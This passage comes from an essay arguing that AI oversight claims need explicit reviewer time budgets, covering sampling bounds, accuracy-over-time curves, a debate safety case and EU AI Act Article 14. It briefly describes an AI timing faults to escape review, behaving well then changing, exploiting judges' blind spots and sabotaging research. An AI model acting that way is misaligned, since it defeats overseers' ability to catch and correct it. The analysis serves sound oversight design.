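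Faults timed to avoid review make the bound wrong, because the calculation assumes that a faulty answer is as likely as any other to be sampled. If reviewers pick only from answers that arrive during office hours, a system could put all its faults into the night's work. Five percent of all answers could then be faulty while every reviewed answer was sound. The company can prevent this by waiting until the day's answers are final and then sampling at random from all of them. But a system could still behave well for ten days and change on the eleventh, and no sample from the first ten days would reveal that.

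The 60% is also a problem because it is an average over whatever faults the company used to test its reviewers. If they catch nearly every arithmetic mistake but never notice an invented medical report, ten clean days put no upper limit on how many reports are invented. Reviewers may not know they have such a gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

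The company could review suspicious answers instead of random ones, which would probably catch more faults. The number it has to review would then depend on how well it can identify suspicious answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. For 10,000 answers at 20 minutes each, the first system would need 163 reviewers and the second 123. The company would also have to keep reviewing some answers at random, because finding no faults in a selected group doesn't set an upper limit on the faults in the rest.

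### Accuracy as a curve over time

The five reviewers could check 240 answers a day at ten minutes per answer, or 60 answers at 40 minutes. Knowing that they catch 60% of faults at 20 minutes per answer doesn't show which would be better.

Lijo borrows a formula from search theory. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the fault is equally likely to find it in any minute, including the first. If κ is about 22 minutes, the reviewer would catch about 60% of faults in 20 minutes.

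But she may first need to read the claim and the policy. If that reading takes eight minutes and she searches a little faster afterwards, she also catches 60% in 20 minutes. The table compares the two cases and gives the 95% limit on the fault rate after ten days without a fault.

| Minutes per answer | Answers reviewed a day | Faults caught, limit (searching from the start) | Faults caught, limit (eight minutes of reading first) |
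|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 37%, 0.34% | 14%, 0.88% |
| 20 | 120 | 60%, 0.42% | 60%, 0.42% |
| 40 | 60 | 84%, 0.59% | 91%, 0.55% |

Researchers should report judges' accuracy at several time limits, as a curve, because a single test at 20 minutes doesn't show how soon reviewers start finding faults. Ten-minute reviews teach the company the most if reviewers can find faults from the first minute, but they are the worst choice in the table if reviewers have to read for eight minutes first.

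Tests of how well people and AI systems *do* work offer a precedent for this. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, released RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems for both AI agents and human experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems when both had 32 hours. Testing only at two hours would have wrongly suggested that the AI systems would also do better over 32 hours.

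METR has since developed other measures of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take human experts longer. It then reports the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR hadn't tested that summer's newest models, so current agents may well have longer horizons.

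To draw such a curve for judges, researchers should give separate groups different time limits, from three minutes to two hours, and tell each group its limit. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that someone who expects to work for a week will use a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day. Interrupting a two-hour group at 3, 10 and 30 minutes would therefore show how far people had got with a two-hour plan, not how well they would do if they knew they had only three minutes.

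If the deadline is fixed, an overseer can use the curve to look up the accuracy at that time. If she needs a certain accuracy, she can look up how long it takes, though the curve may level off before reaching it. If judges plateau at 80% because they share a bias, a claim that needs 95% is false even in principle for those judges with those tools.

### A safety case with no minutes in it

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised to write safety cases, or something like them, for their more dangerous future systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that work. The agent runs for, say, 12 hours in an offline datacentre, doing work that would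 take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues are unusually explicit about quantities. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's mistakes below a certain share of its actions, and sabotage is supposed to require more bad actions than that limit allows in one run. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and at most 0.1% are bad, it takes at most ten bad actions per run, so the argument works only if sabotage needs many more than ten. Buhl and colleagues treat those ten as if a competent saboteur had chosen them. They also include the delay before the company retrains the agent, because a long delay gives the agent time to drift.

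They leave these quantities as symbols, which is reasonable in a sketch, but human time doesn't have even a symbol. The argument depends on an assumption called "good human input", that human judges, as imitated by a model, "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers". Theorems about debate don't fill the gap, because they count the judge's queries and not her minutes. With invented numbers, a budgeted version might read:

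> Each debate about AI research ends on a claim that a machine-learning engineer judges in 30 minutes, using the experiment's code and logs. For every kind of claim on which a debate can end, the engineers accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. These rates hold after the debaters have trained against the engineers' verdicts. Ten engineers judge 800 claims a week, in time for a weekly retraining.

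This is much easier to prove wrong. Someone could run trial debates on claims with known answers and find that engineers need two hours per debate. The engineers could then judge only 200 claims a week, which might be too few to train the model that imitates them.

"For every kind of claim" matters because an average error rate of 10% could hide one kind of claim that nearly every engineer gets wrong, and the agent could learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument, and say nobody knows yet how low the systematic error has to be. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this type with current techniques.

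*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. If developers worked out a time budget early and found that their engineers could judge only 200 claims a week, they could design the debates to need fewer verdicts. If they found this out after training, they might only be able to report that they had too few verdicts.

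### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a legal requirement for human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Article specifies some of the details in a full time budget, but fewer than the debate safety case does:

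| Part of the claim | Debate safety case | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Human judges, imitated by a model | The people assigned to oversight |
| Minutes per item | Nothing | Nothing |
| Help | A debate between AI systems | Suitable interface and interpretation tools |
| The judge's error rates | Low enough systematic error, with no number | Nothing |
| Optimised to persuade? | Yes, and remaining errors count as the worst possible | Only a warning about relying too much on the system |
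| Number of items | A symbol | Nothing |
| When the verdict is due | In time for retraining | While the system is in use |

The Article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if each also rejects 10% of true matches, at least one of them will reject 19%. How accurate each person is depends on how long they have for each face, such as five seconds or five minutes.

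Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that laws like this one assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. He writes this condition as volume times review time per item not exceeding capacity, which is the inequality above with every item reviewed. He gives the example of patent offices, where examiners who get less time per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones.

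Recruitment software is one of the Act's high-risk uses. For a system that recommends which applicants to reject, the requirement that overseers be able "to correctly interpret" its output might become:

> A recruiter trained to use the system spends six minutes reviewing each rejection it recommends, using the application and the system's stated reasons. She upholds at most 10% of the mistaken rejections and overturns at most 5% of the sound ones. She handles 400 recommendations a week, before the applicants hear the result. The provider has not trained the system on recruiters' approval.

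That is 40 hours of work. If the company advertises more jobs and the system recommends 2,000 rejections a week, she has 72 seconds for each. The budgeted claim would then clearly be out of date, but the wording of Article 14 could describe her job just as well as before.

A law that covers so many uses can't sensibly set the same number of minutes for all of them, and Article 14 does require oversight to be proportionate to the risks. But regulators could ask each company to state its own numbers, and they still have time to arrange this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. By October they had published only one,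 on quality management, so a standard on oversight could still include review times and error rates.

### Objections to stating a budget

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, and researchers have measured few of the numbers that a time budget needs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on narrow, mostly artificial tasks. Even good measurements can be misused. In a January note from METR (2026), one of its time-horizon study's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the results are, and that some also mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI system can work alone.

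But a rough range is often enough to judge the claim. If checking one insurance answer takes between 10 and 40 minutes, checking them all takes between 208 and 833 people, and the company has five. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how US states might find mistakes in food-assistance payments, also uses a range. Its main version assumes that a person takes five minutes to check each AI warning, and other versions use 2.5 and ten minutes. Across this range, reviewing cases by risk alone typically cost much more than also using AI warnings, from 8.0 times as much with 2.5-minute checks to 4.2 times as much with ten-minute checks. However, the simulation assumes that a 2.5-minute check catches as many errors as a ten-minute one, and only an accuracy curve could show whether that is true.

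A stated budget can also do harm if managers treat it as a quota. A reviewer told to take 20 minutes may stop at 20 even if she has just noticed something odd. This is a good reason to state the budget as an average, so that she can spend an hour on one answer and five minutes on another. Leaving the budget out wouldn't solve the problem, because her time is limited either way.

Better tools will change the numbers, and may change the two error rates differently. With Worledge and colleagues' assistant for reviewing court cases, reviewers improved on cases where the amount owed should have been lower, mainly by correctly rejecting more of them (up 33 percentage points). On cases with smaller errors, they improved mainly by correctly accepting more (up 13 points).

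Making an AI system more accurate may also fail to lower the share of drafts that go out with an error, because people may check its work less. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if she misses an error. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. If 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong, she should check each for about 12 minutes, and if only 1% are wrong, for less than a minute. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A tool that halved the time to find an error would roughly halve that rate.

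That assumes she knows how often the AI is wrong. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was given an error rate for the drafter that was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may behave differently, but anyone who installs a more reliable system should measure the reviewers again rather than assume they will check as before.

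Faster tools don't remove the need for a budget if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the work needing review grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the day they fall behind by 2.6 years. If the work doubled every year, the delay would be one year. So a budget needs to include a date and the versions of the tools the reviewers used, and it should expire when the tools or the volume of work changes much.

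The formula should change to account for the understanding that reviewers carry over from one answer to the next. For example, people who have checked a proof checker once can use it on every later proof. If F is the time people spend learning about a system, the inequality becomes F + N × r × t ≤ C, where N and C now cover the whole time the system is in use.

Suppose the five insurance reviewers spend 100 hours each learning how their system works, and can then check an answer in five minutes instead of 20. They review nothing for two and a half weeks, then review 480 answers a day instead of 120. By the end of the 17th working day, counting the training, they have reviewed more answers than they would have without it. If the company keeps the system for six months, the 500 hours are about a tenth of the reviewers' time and well worth it, but if it replaces the system every two weeks, the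 reviewers never finish learning one system before the next arrives.

Even after the training, five people review less than 5% of the answers, and a full review would take more than 100 people. The training may also have taught them all the same mistake. If a diagram in the training wrongly shows that the system never sees customers' ages, none of them will look for age discrimination, and they will miss it in 480 answers a day instead of 120.
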